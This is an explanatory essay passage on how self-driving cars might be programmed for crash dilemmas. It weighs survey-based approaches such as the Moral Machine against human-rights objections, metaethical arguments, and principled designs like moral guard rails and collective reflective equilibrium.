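Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Awad and colleagues imagine two programs that would each cut total deaths from 100 to 20. Under program A, 15 passengers and five cyclists die, while under program B, one passenger and 19 cyclists die. The cyclists are hardly safer under B than before, and it seems unfair for an engineer to choose B without asking them.

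Jean-François Bonnefon has made the same complaint about the German ethics commission. According to Paulo and colleagues, he does not object to trusting specialists but regrets that citizens could not voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. Paulo and colleagues add that if the majority's judgment counted for nothing, public morality would be a tyranny of the few. They also cite the political philosopher David Miller, who argues that a theory of justice must be tested partly against people's everyday beliefs about justice.

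However, having a say takes more than contributing data. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) compares moral surveys with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Those guesses had a true value to centre on, and anyone could check it with scales. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, so their average may simply reflect the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a program trained on those people's judgments could learn the hostility.

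Moral views also change because people argue against accepted ones. Opponents of slavery were once in the minority, and an average taken at the time would have treated their views as noise. A trained model fixes the judgments of one population at one moment and gives nobody a way to challenge them. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". Such a model also makes it less clear who is responsible for a decision. You can ask a person who judged a dilemma to explain her answer. Once a company has merged her answer with a million others, she neither controls nor knows about the resulting decisions, and the company can say that the car is only doing what the public wanted.

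Counting people's judgments cannot be the whole problem, because elections also end in a count. The Moral Machine lacked public debate before the count and a chance to reverse the result afterwards. A regulator could provide both by publishing the proposed weights, holding hearings and repeating the exercise every few years. It would also have to recruit the people at risk, including elderly pedestrians and people who cannot afford a car, instead of relying on volunteers who find a website.

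### What a majority may not decide

Critics who start from human rights think some policies are wrong even if everybody has had a say. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life. None of its few exceptions, such as defending a person from unlawful violence or suppressing a riot, resembles programming a car to hit the older of two people. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, race, property or birth. The critics argue that together these articles rule out a law that lets cars always hit the elderly in one country and children in another, whatever the local surveys found. The German ban on weighing personal features rests on the same idea.

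The critics add that each person in a dilemma would otherwise have an equal chance of surviving, and that the program cuts one group's chance to zero. This is doubtful for a single crash, because a car with no rule about age does not choose at random. If it stays on course, the person in front of it dies. The argument works better over many crashes. Suppose 1,000 crashes each involve a child and an elderly person, and either is equally likely to be in front. Cars that stay on course will kill about 500 of each, while cars that follow a rule to spare children will kill 1,000 elderly people.

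Age is still easier to defend as a criterion than sex or status. Everybody who lives long enough is young and then old, so a rule that favours the young mostly moves risk from a person's youth to their old age. A rule that favours executives puts people who never become executives at greater risk throughout their lives. But people who are already old when an age rule takes effect would face the added risk without having had the earlier protection.

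John Harris makes a broader legal objection. In the 1884 case of Dudley and Stephens, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they had acted to save three lives. Harris thinks it naive to suppose that a survey could license cars to kill innocent people when necessity did not excuse the sailors. Paulo and colleagues reply that a democratic legislature can change the law and that a preference is not immoral just because it conflicts with current law. They also distinguish a few people acting in desperation in an emergency from a state setting a general policy in advance for accidents it knows will happen.

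They do accept a limit on majority rule. They would not treat a vote for cars to spare the elderly as a finding about public morality if 70 per cent of the population were elderly, because the majority would have voted against an identifiable minority. On this point they are close to the human-rights critics.

A manufacturer that followed a survey might not be able to rely on it in court, either. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. In *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court explained that nobody can establish this by calling real people to testify about how they would have acted, because the court applies the standard itself. By the same reasoning, 40 million survey responses would not show that a manoeuvre was reasonable.

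Under any of these legal arguments, a company could still count lives or consider who crossed on red, so the public's views have as much influence in the brake-failure case as before.

### If moral facts depend on attitudes

A philosophical argument for descriptive systems starts from the nature of morality. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, contrast moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, with anti-realists, who deny it. A realist might hope to build a "moral microscope", a machine that detects moral facts people have missed. An anti-realist thinks there are no independent facts to detect and can only build a machine that does what people do when they make moral judgments. Paulo and colleagues mention a related view, relativism, which holds that the truth of a moral judgment depends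 on the beliefs, traditions, practices or feelings of individuals or groups. If relativism is right, a survey measures some of the things that make moral judgments true.

LaCroix accepts that if there are no objective moral facts, data from dilemmas may be the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. He calls this beside the point, because many researchers believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring social acceptability. That is a fair complaint about how they describe their work, but it does not refute the argument.

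The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't settle which attitudes to measure. Some anti-realists are error theorists, who think that all claims about right and wrong are false, so a program that copied people's moral judgments would be copying mistakes. Others think moral judgments express feelings or attitudes, but people's attitudes conflict, and that theory gives a developer no reason to average them. Relativists have to say which group counts when a Swedish passenger rides through Singapore. Even one person can give two answers, as the Moral Machine's sliders showed, and a developer who picks one is making a moral choice that relativism doesn't settle.

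A successful copy of human judgment would not be evidence for anti-realism either, since a realist can copy human psychology too. Realists have trouble checking a moral microscope because, as Frank and Klincewicz point out, people could only compare its verdicts with their other values, principles and judgments about cases. In practice, realists and anti-realists both end up consulting people's considered judgments.

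### Advising a regulator or steering a car

Awad and colleagues (2020) defend a more limited use of survey data than these four arguments would allow. They agree that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. Experts who know what the public thinks can adopt its view, use it to break a tie among themselves, or reject it and prepare to explain why. For instance, the German commission prohibited any discrimination by age, but Moral Machine users largely approved of sparing the young, so the commission could expect to have to justify its prohibition. Awad and colleagues also say that the website's data alone are not enough to program cars. Paulo and colleagues take much the same position and treat preferences as one input to regulation.

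This defence answers most of the objections if the data go to a regulator. A commission that reads a survey can reject a prejudice, hear arguments and take responsibility for its decision. But the defence does not cover a program that turns the same survey directly into manoeuvres. Furey and Hill make this point against people who say the Moral Machine was only meant to start a conversation. Three of the Moral Machine's designers also worked on the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, who said it could make "credible decisions" in crash dilemmas. Talat and colleagues argue that any program that issues moral judgments sets norms, even if its makers call it descriptive. This is plainly true in a car, because nobody reviews the program's output before the car acts on it.

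Treating the public's views as "one input" can also mean very different things. If experts consult the public only to break ties, the survey has no effect when the experts agree but decides the matter when they are split, which is likely in the hardest cases.

### Principles that limit the data

Several researchers would still use the data on people's moral views but have principles limit how far the data can determine the car's decisions. To compare their designs, suppose a car's brakes fail with one person straight ahead and another in the next lane, and either person, if hit, would have the same small chance of escaping serious injury. In one version, a child is ahead and an elderly person is in the next lane. In the other, an executive is ahead and a homeless person is in the next lane. In surveys, the public favors sparing the child and the executive. Suppose also that each car stays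 on course unless its design gives it a reason to swerve.

| Design | Child ahead, elderly person in next lane | Executive ahead, homeless person in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the survey | Swerves | Swerves |
| Hybrid value alignment | Probably swerves | Probably stays on course |
| Moral guard rails, based on equal worth | Stays on course | Stays on course |
| Collective reflective equilibrium, with human rights as a tie-breaker | Stays on course | Stays on course |

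Hybrid value alignment is the proposal in *Taking Principles Seriously*. An action plan consists of an action and the reasons for it, and the plan must pass three tests:

1. **Generalisation.** The reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted in the same way.
2. **Autonomy.** The action does not prevent other people from carrying out their own ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent.
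3. **Utility.** No other available action that passes the first two tests has a higher total expected benefit.

Data only supply facts that the tests require, and the principle behind a test determines why those facts matter. Suppose an ambulance crew uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If a survey found that drivers would ignore sirens once all ambulances did this, the plan would fail the generalisation test, because the siren would no longer help the crew arrive sooner.

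With a child ahead, a plan to spare the younger person would still work if every car adopted it. The autonomy test is lenient. In Kim and colleagues' example, a driver may brake hard for a pedestrian although another car is close behind, because it is possible, even if improbable, that nobody will crash into her. Both manoeuvres pass by that standard, since either victim might escape serious injury. The choice then depends on the utility test, and the car swerves because the child probably has more years of life to lose. It would probably swerve even if the public had preferred to spare the elderly, and it would break the German rule on age.

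A plan to spare an executive may fail before that point. If cars recognised executives by their suits, other pedestrians would have a reason to wear suits. The cars could then no longer tell who was an executive, and the plan would fail in the same way as the siren. If the plan avoided this problem, the developer would still have to show that saving the executive does more good in total. LaCroix doubts that anyone knows how to make such a calculation even for a doctor and a criminal, and asks whose utility it would count.

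If both victims were certain to die, both manoeuvres would fail the lenient autonomy test, leaving none for the utility test to compare. Oddly, the design therefore gives no answer in the brake-failure case as described, but gives a definite one if everybody has even the slightest chance of escape.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes "moral guard rails". The program starts with a few moral axioms, such as the worth of every human being, and learns everything else from people. It treats a learned norm as moral knowledge only if it can trace the norm back to an axiom. Otherwise it records the norm as a fact about what a population believes. If the axiom is that all people have equal worth, neither the preference for executives nor, on a strict reading, the preference for children can be traced back to it, so the car stays on course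 in both cases.

Olson also describes a test for such programs. A developer trains the program on ordinary examples, then retrains it with the moral labels reversed and asks the same questions. Its answers about conventions, such as what people wear to a meeting, should change, because a society can decide those, but its basic moral judgments should stay the same. A program that simply copied a survey would fail, because its judgments about homeless people would change with the labels.

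But the guard rails are only as good as the axioms. Olson lists several possible sources for them, including a psychological theory whose foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A developer who took "authority" from that list might use it to justify sparing the executive. Olson raises a version of this worry himself, that encoding axioms could just mean trusting the people who write them more than the people who supply the data. He hopes that very abstract axioms will depend less on any one society's outlook, but they also leave more room for argument about what they imply in a crash.

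Collective reflective equilibrium, from Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (2021), gives public preferences a larger role. Researchers screen the preferences for bias, then compare them with several competing moral theories and principles. The more of these a preference fits, the stronger its claim to guide policy, because more people can accept the result by their own moral standards. Hölzer says that Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker in their book and work through the case of age. Survey results differ on whether to favour the young. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while utilitarianism favours people with more years ahead of them. Because both the public and the theories are divided, the right to non-discrimination decides the case, and the car ignores age.

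Status is an easier case because the preference for executives largely disappears when people can choose equal treatment, so the screening removes most of it. The car ignores status too. Paulo and Kirchmair also want cars to limit active interference, which is a reason to stay on course when the numbers are equal. The car therefore stays on course and the child dies, which many people would find hard to accept.

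The outcome depends on which theories are on the list. If a developer added the "fair innings" view, two theories would favour the child and one would oppose distinctions by age, and the tie-breaker might never be needed. Hölzer suspects that human rights may only repeat a judgment from Kantian ethics, in which case the method counts the same consideration twice. Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), admits that it is not yet clear whether to revise the theory or the intuition when they conflict.

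Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, also disputes two figures behind the book's main finding, that most people want to save the larger group. The book reports that 81.6 per cent of Bigman and Gray's second sample chose this and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks the two numbers are swapped. That is unlikely, because in Bigman and Gray's first study 60.0 per cent chose to save more lives and 39.7 per cent chose equal treatment. If Hölzer were right, support for equal treatment would have doubled after a change of wording that reduced it on other questions.

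Even with the book's figures, the brake-failure case remains open. Paulo and Kirchmair's rule of saving the greater number favours steering into the barrier, while respecting traffic rules and limiting interference favour staying on course. Human rights do not resolve this conflict, because neither manoeuvre discriminates. Like Davnall, Hölzer would make braking the default, though he would let a car swerve if it could predict the result well enough. He cites a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping that permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking for everyone involved and does not cause another collision. Braking by default is sensible when the brakes work, but it does not settle this case.
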